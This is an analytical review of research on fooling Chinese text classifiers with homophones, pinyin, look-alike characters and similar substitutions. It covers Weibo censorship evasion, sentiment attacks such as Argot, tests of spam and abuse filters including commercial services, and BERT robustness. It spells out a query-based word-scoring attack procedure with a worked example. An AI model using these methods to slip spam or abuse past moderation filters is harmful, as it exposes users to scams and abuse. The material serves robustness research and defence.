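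New sensitive words were still appearing almost daily in 2025, according to a year-end review by China Digital Times (2025). Users referred to Xi as 新加坡 (Xīnjiāpō, "Singapore"), which has the same initials, and as "i in ing", which is his name in pinyin without the opening consonants. Some turned to English phrases such as "she dripping" because usable Chinese homophones were running out. The review adds that outsiders may not understand such heavily disguised references. It also mentions a patriotic user who was banned for accidentally writing a homophone of an insult to Xi while cheering on naval exercises.

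### Filters, censors and classifiers

The 2015 experiment tested Weibo's whole system at once, so when an altered post disappeared, the researchers couldn't tell whether a word list, a censor or a penalty against the account was responsible. Internal records from 2011 to 2014, which a former employee gave to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), show that an algorithm flagged posts and employees then decided what to do with them, under instructions that changed with the news (CPJ, *The business of censorship*, 2016). Zhu and colleagues couldn't establish whether Weibo used more advanced language software.

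The results are therefore weak evidence of how a trained classifier would cope with homophones. A keyword filter has nothing left to match once the banned word is gone, whereas a classifier also uses the rest of the post and might still recognise the topic. But if the classifier returns a confidence score, an attacker who can query it can try each homophone and keep the one that lowers the score most, instead of choosing at random. Weibo's users could not do this. Argot, an early automatic attack on Chinese classifiers, later used the 2015 idea.

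## The first automatic attacks on sentiment classifiers, 2019 to 2020

In 2019 and 2020, researchers published three programs that automatically alter Chinese texts to fool a classifier. Their main targets were sentiment classifiers, which label a review as positive or negative. WordHandling, by Wenqi Wang and colleagues (2019), replaces words with homophones. CWordAttacker, by Tong and colleagues (2020), replaces words with pinyin or traditional characters. *Argot*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020), combines sound-based substitution with four other kinds of change.

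Unlike the 2015 program for Weibo, these programs can query the classifier to find which words affect its output and to check whether each replacement works.

### Scoring and replacing words

The basic procedure comes from attacks on English classifiers, such as the one that Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, built around synonyms. In its simplest form for Chinese, it has six steps:

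1. Submit the original text and note the label and the confidence score.
2. Divide the text into words.
3. Delete one word, submit what is left and note how far the confidence falls. Put the word back and do the same for every other word.
4. Sort the words by the size of the fall.
5. Replace the word at the top of the list and submit the new text. If the label has changed, stop.
6. If it hasn't, keep the replacement and go on to the next word.

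The score of a word w is f_y(x) − f_y(x without w), where f_y(x) is the classifier's confidence that text x has its original label y.

Suppose a classifier gives a negative label, with a confidence of 0.86, to the hotel review 位置不错，但是房间有点脏，很失望 ("The location is good, but the room is a bit dirty, very disappointed"). All numbers in this example are invented.

| Deleted word | Confidence in "negative" | Score |
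|---|---|---|
| 失望 ("disappointed") | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| 脏 ("dirty") | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 但是 ("but") | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 有点 ("a bit") | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| 很 ("very") | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| 房间 ("room") | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 位置 ("location") | 0.87 | −0.01 |
| 不错 ("good") | 0.95 | −0.09 |

不错 has a score below zero because removing it makes the review look more negative. The program starts with 失望 (shīwàng) and replaces it with 湿望, which sounds the same but means nothing. Confidence in the negative label falls to 0.61, so the label doesn't change.

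The program then tries two replacements for 脏 (zāng). The exact homophone 赃 ("stolen goods") lowers the confidence to 0.52, and the near-homophone 张 (zhāng, a common surname) lowers it to 0.46. With only two labels, the classifier switches to positive at 0.46, and the program stops. The altered review is 位置不错，但是房间有点张，很湿望. The attack took 12 queries and changed two of the 14 characters, a perturbation rate of 14%.

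Most readers would find 赃 easier to decode than 张, because it sounds exactly like 脏 and looks similar. The program still substituted 张 because it only checks the classifier's output.

The procedure also needs confidence scores. None of the eight deletions in the example changes the label, so if the classifier returned only labels, all eight words would seem equally unimportant. In a 2022 extended version of *Argot*, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some commercial services return only the label or limit the number of queries.

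Deleting a word is also only a rough guide to the effect of replacing it. Deleting 不 from 不好 ("not good") reverses the meaning, whereas replacing 不 with its homophone 布 ("cloth") produces 布好, which isn't a word and may have a much smaller effect. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier Chinese attacks for relying on a single way of finding important words. Their method also uses a language model to predict words for each position and considers how much the predictions vary.

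The scoring step takes one query per word, so long texts require many queries. Chen and Liu, in *CRank*, call it essential to such attacks but too inefficient for practical use.

### WordHandling and CWordAttacker

WordHandling and CWordAttacker both follow this general plan in a black-box setting. They differ mainly in what they replace the important words with. For 脏 ("dirty"), WordHandling could use 赃, while CWordAttacker could use "zang" or the traditional character 髒.

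Traditional characters are the older forms still used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Replacing 脏 with 髒 changes the script but keeps the same word, so it is not a sound-based substitution. Many mainland readers recognise common traditional characters, and a developer can reverse most of these changes with a standard conversion table before the text reaches the classifier. Converting "zang" back to the right character is harder because several characters share the spelling.

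Zhang, Wu and colleagues later ran both programs against the eleven sentiment classifiers that they used to test their own attack on characters with several readings. Two of the classifiers were a CNN (convolutional neural network), which looks for short patterns of neighbouring words or characters, and an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads the text in order and carries information forward. These were the results on one of the three datasets:

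| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Accuracy under WordHandling | Accuracy under CWordAttacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 79.66% | 72.58% | 71.22% |
| CNN | 76.33% | 68.38% | 66.37% |

Across all eleven classifiers, accuracy fell by an average of 8.9 percentage points under WordHandling and 9.6 under CWordAttacker. The CWordAttacker figures combine pinyin with traditional characters, so they don't show how much pinyin alone lowered accuracy.

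Dividing the fall in accuracy by the original accuracy gives an approximate success rate. WordHandling lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 7.08 points from 79.66%, so the attack changed the label of at least 8.9% of the reviews that the LSTM had labelled correctly. The other three results in the table give rates between 10% and 13%.

These rates are far lower than the 94% to nearly 100% that Argot achieved in its own tests. An attack with a 97.7% success rate would cut a classifier's accuracy from 90% to about 2%. Homophones are unlikely to explain the gap, since Argot uses them too. The datasets and classifiers were different, and a program that keeps changing words until the label flips will succeed much more often than one with a tight limit on changes. Zhang, Wu and colleagues were also comparing WordHandling and CWordAttacker with their own attack, so they had little reason to get the best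 results out of them.

### Argot's five kinds of change

*Argot* states that nobody had studied such attacks in Chinese before, although WordHandling had appeared the previous year. Its researchers started from five operations that worked in English, such as inserting a space into a word or swapping two letters, and looked for Chinese equivalents. They settled on these five kinds of change:

- **Synonyms:** replace a word with one of similar meaning from a dictionary, such as 宾馆 for 酒店 (both "hotel").
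- **Shuffling:** change the order of the characters within a word, such as 店酒 for 酒店.
- **Splitting:** write the parts of a character separately, such as 女子 for 好.
- **Shape:** use a character that looks similar, such as 狠 for 很.
- **Sound:** use a word that sounds the same or nearly the same.

The researchers call the last kind "pinyin", but the program never writes Latin letters. It converts a word to pinyin, possibly alters the pinyin, and converts the result back into different characters. It has three rules for this:

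| Rule | Original | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Same pinyin | 年 (nián, "year") | 碾 (niǎn, "roller") |
| Swap an/ang, en/eng or in/ing | 脏 (zāng, "dirty") | 簪 (zān, "hairpin") |
| Swap c/ch, z/zh or s/sh | 脏 (zāng, "dirty") | 张 (zhāng, a surname) |

The first example comes from the 2022 version of Argot. Its tones differ, so "same pinyin" evidently means the same pinyin without tones. Argot has no rule for n and l.

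The program finds important words by deletion, as in the hotel example, but its method for choosing which change to keep is more careful. In each round, it makes five altered versions of the text for each important word, one for each kind of change. If the classifier mislabels any version, the attack ends. Otherwise, the program keeps the version that lowered the classifier's confidence most and starts the next round from there.

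The program needs roughly 250 to 350 queries to attack a review of 80 characters, the average length in the tests, over four to six rounds. Such a review has about 50 words, so finding the important ones takes about 51 queries. If the program treats ten words as important, each round can take another 50.

Zhang and colleagues report how long their attack took instead of the number of queries. In the review tests, it took 0.21 to 0.58 seconds per character, or 17 to 46 seconds for an 80-character review. That is fast on a researcher's own computer, but a platform could easily notice an account that submits hundreds of nearly identical reviews.

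The program also seems to try only one sound-based replacement for a word at a time, out of possibly hundreds, because it makes only one version per kind of change. A more thorough search might succeed more often or find replacements that are easier to read, but it would need many more queries.

### Success rates on reviews and news

For the sentiment tests, the researchers collected 15,471 negative and 16,188 positive reviews of hotels, books and electronic products from shopping websites. They checked the reviews by hand and removed any that were very short or had an ambiguous label. They used 80% of the reviews for training and the rest, about 6,300, for validation.

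The classifiers were a CNN and an LSTM, each in a word-based and a character-based version. All four classified 89% or 90% of the reviews correctly. The word vectors came from Chinese Wikipedia, which is mostly formal writing and so probably contained few wrong characters.

The researchers also tested targeted attacks on a CNN that sorted news stories into five categories: affairs, education, finance, society and sports. The stories were much longer, averaging about 1,000 characters. The table gives the success rate followed by the perturbation rate. The white-box results are from Liu and colleagues. The news figures are averages over the 20 possible pairs of original and target category.

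| Test | Word-based model | Character-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, CNN, black-box | 98.31%, 9% changed | 93.73%, 14% changed |
| Reviews, LSTM, black-box | 99.05%, 9% changed | 99.73%, 13% changed |
| Reviews, CNN, white-box | 97.88%, 13% changed | 99.73%, 10% changed |
| Reviews, LSTM, white-box | 98.99%, 12% changed | 99.93%, 10% changed |
| News, CNN, black-box | 99.4%, 5% changed | 98.0%, 20% changed |
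| News, CNN, white-box | 99.5%, 4% changed | 99.3%, 11% changed |

The black-box attacks on reviews succeeded 97.7% of the time on average. In an 80-character review, a perturbation rate of 9% to 14% means 7 to 11 changed characters.

The success rate is a share of the reviews in the validation set. *Argot* doesn't say whether this includes reviews that the classifier had already labelled wrongly, but it makes little difference when the rates are so high. The character-based CNN got 11% of the reviews wrong. Even if all of these counted as successes, the attack would have changed the classifier's label on 93% of the rest (82.73 of the remaining 89 percentage points).

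Zhang and colleagues found that the attack's success rate rose with the length of the text, probably because longer texts have more words to change. They had removed the shortest reviews, so their results may overstate how well the attack works on one-line comments. The success rate fell when they capped the share of characters that the program could change, although they describe it as still relatively high with the tighter caps.

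Some attacks on news stories also changed far more of the text than the averages suggest. Attempts to make the character-based CNN classify education stories as sports succeeded 84% of the time, and the successful ones changed an average of 37% of the characters. Xiao and colleagues found that sentences became hard to understand when they replaced more than 30% of the characters with homophones. Argot's other kinds of changes may be easier to read, but many of these stories were probably still hard to follow.

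### How much of the success comes from sound

All the success rates in the table combine the five kinds of change. The program used sound-based substitution most often overall. After that, it relied more on look-alike characters against character-based models and on shuffling against word-based models.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the popularity of sound-based changes to the large number of possible replacements. Part of the reason may be that almost every character has a homophone, so these changes are nearly always available. By contrast, synonym replacement requires a dictionary entry, shuffling requires a word of at least two characters, and Argot splits only characters with certain structures.

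Liu and colleagues also ran Argot with one kind of change at a time, which better measures the effect of sound-based changes. Against the character-based CNN in the black-box setting, Argot succeeded 70.1% of the time with sound-based changes alone, 80.1% with shape-based changes alone, and 93.73% when it could use all five kinds of change. Attacks limited to one kind also had to alter more of the text.

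Sound-based substitution was effective on its own, but not the most effective option against this model, and the headline figures of 94% to nearly 100% overstate its effect. Liu and colleagues found that sound and shape substitutions had the highest success rates on all the models they tested, ahead of shuffling, splitting and synonyms.

Even this comparison doesn't fully separate shape from sound, because many look-alike characters are also homophones. Chinese characters often contain a part that hints at their sound, and characters that share this part tend to look and sound alike. In one example from the 2022 paper, Argot replaced 很 ("very") with 狠 ("ruthless") in a product review that begins 很不错呀 ("very good"), and the character-based CNN's label changed from positive to negative. The paper lists this as a change of shape, but both characters are pronounced hěn, so the sound rule could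 have produced it too.

Xia and Zhang (2025), in *Chinese Adversarial Examples Generation Based on Adaptive Beam Search Algorithm*, criticise existing Chinese attacks for using simple strategies that treat features of the language in isolation. Replacements like 狠 show why combining these features could help. Such replacements are probably among the easiest to read, since the reader can use both sound and shape to recognise the original character, but Argot's rules don't favour them.

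### Why word-based models needed fewer changes

Zhang and colleagues conclude that character-based models are generally more robust than word-based ones. The clearest evidence comes from the news test, where successful black-box attacks changed 5% of the characters for the word-based CNN and 20% for the character-based one. In the black-box tests on reviews, attacks also needed fewer changes to fool the word-based models, although they succeeded slightly more often against the character-based LSTM than against the word-based one.

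Liu and colleagues suggest that the cause is words missing from the model's vocabulary. When 湿望 replaces 失望 ("disappointed") in the hotel review, a word-based model loses the whole word. A character-based model loses 失 but still uses the normal vector for 望, which will have appeared in many training reviews that express disappointment.

If the change also breaks up a neighbouring word, a single altered character can cost a word-based model two or three words.

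In one example from the 2022 paper, changing a single character was enough to make the word-based CNN misclassify a notice about self-study exam results. The notice mentions January 2010 twice. Argot replaced the second 年 ("year") with 碾 ("roller"), and the CNN's label changed from education to affairs. The words about exams and results were unchanged, and a wrong character between "2010" and "January" would confuse few readers. The error suggests that either the notice was close to the classifier's border between the two categories or the classifier was relying on details that have little to do with education.

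In the white-box tests on reviews, however, the character-based models were easier to fool, and the attacks changed 10% of the characters, compared with 12% or 13% for the word-based models. This may be because Argot ranks single characters instead of words in the white-box attack on character-based models, so it can change the one character that matters without changing the one next to it. In the black-box attack, it ranks whole words for both kinds of model.

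Character-based models are therefore more robust only in some cases. They were more robust when the attacker chose whole words to change, as all three of these programs do in a black-box setting. When the attacker could choose individual characters, these models were still more robust on news but not on reviews.

### The reader study

To check that people could still read the altered texts, Zhang and colleagues picked 50 at random and recruited 25 volunteers. They were native speakers aged around 24, half of them women. For each text, they saw the original and the altered version together, then said whether the altered text was comprehensible, what its label was, and how well it preserved the original meaning on a scale from 0 to 5.

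| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| The altered text is readable | 84% |
| Same label as the original | 91% |
| Average score for meaning | 4.6 out of 5 |

The paper describes the first two results as shares of the volunteers, but 91% of 25 people would be 22.75 people, so at least that figure is more likely a share of all their answers.

The main weakness is that the volunteers could see the original text. A reader who has just seen 很失望 will have no trouble understanding 很湿望, but would have to work it out without the original. The study therefore shows that people could accept the altered text as a version of the original, which is much easier than recovering the original from it. Readers in the 2015 Weibo study, who had no originals, recovered all the replaced words in fewer than a third of readings.

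The score for meaning also looks generous. Suppose 84% is the share of answers that called a text readable. Even if all those texts got the full 5 points for meaning, the other 16% would need to average 2.5 points to bring the overall average to 4.6. The volunteers apparently gave at least half marks for meaning, on average, to texts they had just called unreadable, which makes sense only if they were relying on the original text.

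Asking readers to label a review is also a weak test of whether they understood it, because they can tell that it is negative from one or two words and miss the rest. This matters less for reviews than for messages where the altered words carry the main information, such as the name of a product or person.

Even taken at face value, these results lower the success rate. If 97.7% of attacks change the classifier's label and readers give the original label 91% of the time, about 89% of attacks meet both conditions. Using the 84% figure for readability instead gives about 82%. These estimates assume that the 50 texts were typical and that a text's effect on readers is unrelated to how hard it was to fool the classifier. The rates would probably be even lower if readers had not been shown the originals.

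The study also doesn't report how readable sound-based substitutions are compared with the other changes. Synonyms are normal Chinese, and readers can usually put shuffled characters back in order easily, so both may have raised the average readability.

### Adding pinyin to the classifier

Zhang and colleagues also tested a defense that gives the classifier a pinyin embedding, a vector representing the text's pronunciation, alongside the usual vector for its written form. A homophone changes the written-form vector but may leave the pinyin vector the same. The defense reduced the attack success rate only from 70.1% to 65.4%.

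The 2020 paper doesn't explain why the starting success rate is 70.1% when its other success rates are above 93%. The 2022 version clarifies that the test used the character-based CNN in the black-box setting and that Argot could make only sound-based changes. The pinyin defence stopped only about one in fifteen of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, even though they were the kind it should have helped with. A similar defence that gave the model information about the shape of characters lowered the success rate of shape-only attacks from 80.1% to 77.7%.

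Neither paper gives the number of reviews used in the test. A fall of 4.7 points would be far too large to be chance if the test used all 6,300 reviews in the validation set, but it could easily be chance if the test used only 300.

One possible reason the pinyin helped so little is that some of Argot's changes alter it too. Replacing 脏 (zāng) with 张 (zhāng), for example, changes both vectors. A replacement with a different tone also changes the pinyin vector if the model's pinyin includes tones.

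The model also still receives the wrong character. Si and colleagues' pinyin-based version of BERT was immune to exact homophones because pinyin was its only input. Argot's target received conflicting character and pinyin inputs, and ordinary training doesn't teach a model to rely on the pinyin in that case. In clean training data, the character almost always determines the pinyin, so the pinyin adds very little information and the model can learn to ignore it.

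An attacker who can query the improved classifier can adapt to it. If one homophone no longer lowers the classifier's confidence, the attack program moves on to another word.

Adversarial training might make a model rely more on the pinyin. It adds altered texts with their correct labels to the training data, which would give the model many examples where the character is wrong but the pinyin is right. Liu and colleagues decided not to test this because generating the texts takes a long time and the method offers limited protection against attacks that aren't in the training data. The second objection is weaker for sound-based substitution than for attacks in general, since a developer can list most of the likely replacements in advance.

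## Spam and abuse filters, 2019 to 2022

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at several universities and at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, collected messages in which spammers and abusive commenters had disguised words, and measured how many of these messages an ordinary classifier missed. They also ran automatic attacks on their own classifiers and on the filters that Chinese technology companies sell.

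### How filters differ from sentiment classifiers

Unlike most people who write negative hotel reviews, spammers want a classifier to mislabel their text while customers still understand it. They benefit only when the filter labels spam as normal, so recall on spam matters more than overall accuracy.

A spammer also gets much less feedback than the attack programs in the sentiment tests. Often the spammer learns only whether the message appears, and may lose the account after a few failures. But a spammer hardly needs to calculate which words matter, since an advertisement asking people to get in touch on WeChat, a messaging app, for example, has to mention WeChat somehow.

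Filter developers can also adapt, by adding disguised messages to the training data or undoing simple disguises before the classifier receives the text. *Chinese Spam Detection Using a Hybrid BiGRU-CNN Network*, for example, describes a detector that first converts look-alike letters and unusual number symbols to their standard forms. Li, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Model Robustness by Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge into Semantic Representation*, call this arms race "extremely fierce" and expect attackers to switch to new variations once they notice a defence.

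### Variants in real spam

Spammers often combine substitutions based on sound with ones based on shape. *TextShield* (Li, Du et al., 2020) reproduces a WeChat advertisement for sex services that has 茄莪薇芯 in place of 加我微信 (jiā wǒ wēixìn, "add me on WeChat"). 薇 (wēi) is an exact homophone of 微, and 芯 (xīn) differs from 信 (xìn) only in tone. 莪 (é) doesn't sound like 我 (wǒ), but it is 我 with a few strokes added on top.

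*Detect Camouflaged Spam Content via StoneSkipping* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) used about 98,000 real text messages, in which the spam was mostly false advertising and scams, and about 75,000 real product reviews, in which it was mostly abuse. Professionals labelled both collections by hand, and just under half of the texts in each were spam.

The paper gives an average of 297 variants per character and a maximum of 2,332. These figures almost certainly count the variants spammers could have written, not the ones they did write. The researchers built a network of 25,949 characters with 7,705,051 links between characters that look or sound alike, which is an average of 297 links per character. Only 1,508,768 of the links, about 20%, are based on sound, and many of the characters are rare.

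Jiang and colleagues trained their classifiers only on texts with the original characters and put all the variants in the test set. Each classifier was the same small CNN with a different set of character vectors. The recall estimates below are calculated from the reported accuracy and F1, assuming that F1 refers to the spam class. With ordinary vectors, for example, the classifier got 30.7% of the 37,299 test reviews wrong, or about 11,450. F1 equals 2c ÷ (2c + errors), where c is the number of spam texts caught, so an F1 of 0.560 means the classifier caught about 7,290 of the 17,299 spam reviews, or 42%.

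| Method | Text messages: accuracy | Text messages: spam caught | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: spam caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary character vectors | 80.7% | about 64% | 69.3% | about 42% |
| Spelling correction | 78.2% | about 59% | 68.8% | about 41% |
| StoneSkipping | 85.1% | about 76% | 85.4% | about 73% |

StoneSkipping, the researchers' own method, adds information from the network of similar characters to the ordinary vectors. The spelling corrector did slightly worse than ordinary vectors, perhaps because it was built for accidental typos.

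It is unclear how much of the spam was missed because of the variants. Jiang and colleagues don't say how many test texts contained variants or report results for the same texts with the original characters restored. Some of the abusive reviews had no variants and may simply have been hard to classify.

### How far ordinary classifiers fell

*TextShield* has clearer figures because it kept disguised and undisguised texts apart. The researchers collected 40,000 public comments for each of two tasks, detecting abuse and detecting pornography, from sites including Weibo and the shopping site Taobao. A commercial filter roughly labelled the comments, and native speakers then relabelled them. This left 10,000 toxic and 10,000 normal comments per task, averaging about 40 characters, which the researchers checked by hand to make sure none contained disguised words. They set aside another 2,000 toxic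 comments per task that each contained at least one disguised word.

Annotators sorted the disguised words into six kinds, which covered more than 98% of the examples:

| Kind of change | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Extra character inserted | 智障 → 智&障 | "idiot" |
| Pinyin | 智障 → zhi zhang | "idiot" |
| Character split into parts | 炸弹 → 火乍弓单 | "bomb" |
| Traditional character | 裸体 → 裸體 | "nude" |
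| Similar shape | 赌博 → 堵搏 | "gambling" |
| Similar sound | 色情 → 涩情 | "pornography" |

Insertions and pinyin were the most common kinds, probably because they are the easiest to type. Traditional characters were among the least common, and Li and colleagues suggest this is because platforms can easily convert them back. The "similar shape" example above, 堵搏, is also an exact homophone of 赌博 (dǔbó), so shape and sound overlap here as they do in Argot's 狠 for 很.

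The ordinary classifiers were a CNN and an LSTM that read single characters. They learned only from the undisguised comments.

| Classifier and task | Accuracy on undisguised comments | Disguised comments caught, one variant | Disguised comments caught, more than three variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, abuse | 88% | 48.8% | 45.8% |
| CNN, pornography | 90% | 49.6% | 39.8% |
| LSTM, abuse | 86% | 35.0% | 32.8% |
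| LSTM, pornography | 87% | 47.7% | 47.3% |

The first column of figures isn't directly comparable with the other two, because it covers both toxic and normal comments, whereas every disguised comment was toxic. But it does limit how many undisguised toxic comments each model could have missed. If half of the undisguised comments were toxic and the CNN misclassified 12% of the total, it missed at most 24% of the toxic ones. Its recall on abuse therefore fell from at least 76% to less than 49%, and the LSTM's fell from at least 72% to 35% or less.

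Disguising a single word caused most of this drop. Comments with more than three variants were only slightly harder to catch, except for the CNN on pornography. In a 40-character comment, one insult may be the only strong sign of abuse, so disguising it can leave the classifier with little else to use.

The researchers also restored the original words in all the disguised comments by hand, but used the restored versions only to measure spelling correction. Running the classifiers on those versions would have shown how much of the loss was due to the disguises, because people who disguise their insults might also write differently in other ways.

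The 2021 study, by some of the same researchers, found a smaller but still large fall in accuracy on spam from Taobao. The classifiers had to recognise advertisements that lure customers into risky offline activities. A CNN classified 92.8% of ordinary comments correctly but caught only 63.0% of 1,000 real advertisements with disguised words. An LSTM fell from 89.3% to 61.8%. A classifier with the researchers' own defence caught 91.6%. The advertisements it caught had an average of 1.84 variants each, compared with 1.23 for those the CNN caught, so the extra ones were mostly more heavily disguised.

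These are real messages, but the tests differ from a working filter in two ways. The classifiers in *TextShield* had never seen a disguised word in training, whereas a platform's filter probably has, so the figures may make filters look weaker than they are. The researchers also collected public comments, which excluded any that a platform had already blocked, so the sample probably contains too many of the disguises that work.

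The studies also don't show how common disguised messages are. The researchers assembled the 2,000 disguised comments for each task, so that number doesn't indicate what share of all toxic comments are disguised.

### Automatic attacks on the same classifiers

*TextShield* also tested a more systematic attack by adapting TextBugger, an attack program for English, to make the six kinds of change. Like Argot, the adapted program used confidence scores to find important words and kept the change that worked best. It could alter up to four words per text, and the result had to score at least 0.75 on an automated measure of similarity in meaning to the original.

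| Classifier and task | Attack success rate | Average words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, abuse | 86.0% | 2.19 | 66 |
| CNN, pornography | 83.9% | 2.12 | 61 |
| LSTM, abuse | 89.1% | 1.87 | 62 |
| LSTM, pornography | 84.6% | 2.11 | 61 |

The success rate is a share of 2,000 texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. The researchers drew these texts from about 4,000 comments, only half of them toxic, and the classifiers mislabelled some of the toxic ones. Some of the 2,000 were therefore probably harmless comments that the attack made look toxic, which doesn't help a spammer. *TextShield* doesn't give a separate rate for toxic comments.

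The paper also doesn't give a separate rate for sound-based changes. The classifiers were especially sensitive to pinyin, most of all when it contained a deliberate typo. The researchers point out that pinyin replaces one or two characters with a string of letters, and a character-based model has to process each letter separately. This also explains why changing about two words meant adding, deleting or replacing eight or nine characters, roughly a fifth of a typical comment.

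The automatic attack fooled the classifiers at least 84% of the time, while the classifiers missed between about 50% and 67% of the real disguised comments. This gap is expected, since the program could test each change and people mostly have to guess. The program also rarely inserted extra characters, which real users did often, so the success rates are a poor guide to how a filter would cope with the usual mix of changes.

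The researchers had no human readers check the altered texts. They relied on the similarity program, which gave the texts average scores of about 0.86 to 0.91. These scores are weak evidence that people could read the texts, particularly those with misspelled pinyin, because a similarity score doesn't measure whether a person would recognise the word.

### Tests of commercial filters

Two of the studies measured how commercial filters handled altered texts. *TextShield* covers four services, whose operators had all claimed to handle variants based on shape and sound. The researchers used the same attack program as before.

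| Service | Abuse: accuracy | Abuse: attack success | Pornography: accuracy | Pornography: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba GreenNet | 77.8% | 86.8% | 86.9% | 88.4% |
| Baidu TextCensoring | 76.3% | 93.8% | 89.2% | 89.7% |
| Huawei Moderation | 70.4% | 88.8% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Netease Yidun | 80.5% | 90.3% | 82.3% | 81.8% |

The attacks changed fewer than two words per text on average and took 33 to 51 queries. The services were about as easy to fool as the researchers' own unprotected classifiers, which suggests that any protection they had against variants was weak. But the program used the services as a paying customer would and received a confidence score for every query, which someone posting on a platform normally doesn't get.

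The extended study of Argot also tested it in conditions closer to a spammer's. Liu and colleagues used Argot to alter 300 messages from a collection of real spam texts without querying Baidu's commercial filter. They then submitted the altered messages to the filter, and 30% got past it. In the one example they show, the filter had classified the original message as malicious promotion with 100% confidence and the altered one as normal.

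With only 300 messages, the true success rate for similar texts could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 35%. A bigger problem is that the researchers don't report how many of the original messages the service would have let through. If it had passed 10% of them anyway, 30 of the 90 successes would have nothing to do with Argot, and the changes would have worked on only 60 of the other 270, or 22%.

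Liu and colleagues argue that even 30% is serious because people in China receive about 40 million spam messages a day. Multiplying the two gives 12 million messages a day, but this assumes every spammer would use such a program and no filter would adapt to it.

The 30% figure combines all five of Argot's kinds of change, so the effect of the sound-based changes alone is unknown. The paper includes a reader study but reports no readability results for the spam messages. The abstract also mentions spam tests on local models (classifiers the researchers run themselves), but the paper gives no results from such tests.

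Both studies tested Baidu's service, and the results were 30% without queries and about 90% or more with them. Feedback from the filter is the most obvious explanation for the gap, but the texts were also different, the service may have changed between the tests, and Argot never writes pinyin in Latin letters, which was one of TextBugger's most effective changes. The 30% figure is probably the better guide to what a spammer who can't see confidence scores could achieve.

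### Whether retraining carries over to new variants

The simplest response to disguised spam is to collect it, label it and retrain the filter. In the 2021 study, Li and colleagues claim that such methods usually work only against known variants. That is plausible, but they compared their defence only with spelling correction and didn't test retraining. A direct test would be to train a classifier on some variants of each word and measure its recall on the others. Jiang and colleagues came closest, but they kept all variants out of the training data, so they measured only how a filter performs without training on any.

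*TextShield* offers indirect evidence that training on artificial variants does carry over to variants written by people. Its defence first uses a translation model to try to restore the original text, then gives the classifier vectors for each character's meaning, shape and sound. The translation model learned from 2 million sentence pairs per task, with the alterations made by a program. Adding only this model raised the CNN's recall from 48.8% to 85.7% on real abusive comments containing one variant, and from 49.6% to 90.9% on pornographic ones.

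The same 2 million pairs could have served to retrain the classifier directly, but the researchers didn't try this.

The improvement was limited, particularly for substitutions based on sound. The researchers had designed the artificial changes to match what real users do, so the real comments contained new examples of familiar kinds of change rather than new kinds. Even among these, the translation model corrected more than 60% of inserted characters, but fewer than 20% of the homophones in abusive comments and fewer than 30% of those in pornographic ones. An inserted symbol is easy to recognise as out of place, but a homophone is an ordinary character, and the model has to identify which of many similar-sounding characters the writer meant.

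Some variants are also several steps away from the original. According to the 2021 study, spammers commonly write 崴 for the 微 in 微信 ("WeChat"), although the study's network of similar characters does not link the two directly. 崴 is normally pronounced wǎi. It contains 威 (wēi), an exact homophone of 微, so a spammer could have replaced 微 with 威 and then 威 with the similar-looking 崴. Dictionaries also give 崴 a rare reading, wēi, which a program that stores one reading per character would miss. A developer who lists only the homophones of 微 might therefore leave out a variant already in common use.

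Retraining can also harm other users. 薇 is common in women's names, and a filter trained on examples of 薇 drawn mostly from disguised WeChat advertisements could wrongly flag harmless comments about someone called 薇, unless the training data includes enough of those comments too.

*TextShield* has the best measurement of how much attackers gain by adapting to a defence. The researchers created 1,000 altered texts that fooled each unprotected classifier, then gave the same texts to the classifiers with the full defence. Between 7% and 12% still worked. When the attack program could query the defended classifiers directly, its success rate rose to between 22% and 34%. The defence still prevented most attacks, but testing it only on the old texts would have understated the attackers' success rate by a factor of two to four.

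A spammer without confidence scores can't adapt this efficiently, but can send many versions of a message, see which ones appear, and reuse a successful one until the platform notices it. If each version independently had a 10% chance of passing, the chance of getting at least one of ten through would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The real figure would be lower because the versions share most of their words and so tend to pass or fail together.

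Spammers can adapt only within limits, because customers still have to understand the message. Jiang and colleagues note that spammers usually disguise only the most sensitive words. A platform that often retrains its classifier on variants of a few dozen such words could make the easiest disguises useless and push spammers towards ones that fewer customers can read.

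## Attacks on pretrained Chinese models, 2020 to 2025

The CNNs and LSTMs in the earlier tests were trained mostly on labelled reviews or comments. By 2020, many developers were instead starting from BERT or a variant such as RoBERTa. BERT is pretrained to predict hidden characters in a huge collection of text from the characters around them. The standard Chinese version reads single characters, so a substitution can't change how the neighbouring text is split.

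This training should help against homophones. A model that can fill the gap in 很_望 with 失 (shī) has much of the information it needs to handle 很湿望 ("very disappointed", with the wrong second character). But BERT can use only the context, whereas a human reader can also use the sound.

### What context can repair

Replacing a few random characters rarely changes BERT's label. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Chinese BERT Classifiers*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) replaced two random characters in each of 1,000 news titles with unrelated ones, and the label changed only 4% of the time.

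Models perform worse as the number of wrong characters increases. *Exploring the Usage of Chinese Pinyin in Pretraining* (2023) reports that BERT's average F1 on four datasets fell from 86.2% to 68.7% after the researchers added 20% noise, consisting of characters with the same or a similar sound. With that many errors, some of the characters BERT would use to correct a wrong one are also wrong.

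A few well-chosen changes do far more damage than random ones. Wang, Li and colleagues also ran a white-box attack, which used the model's parameters to find the most damaging characters. It changed the label of every title while replacing an average of 1.6 characters. The replacements weren't homophones, so the result isn't evidence about sound in particular, but it shows how much BERT can depend on one character. In a report about a robbery in which a female shop owner died, the attack replaced 女 ("female") with the surname 庾 (Yǔ), and the label changed from society to entertainment. In the training data, 庾 had appeared only in entertainment news, as part of a celebrity's name.

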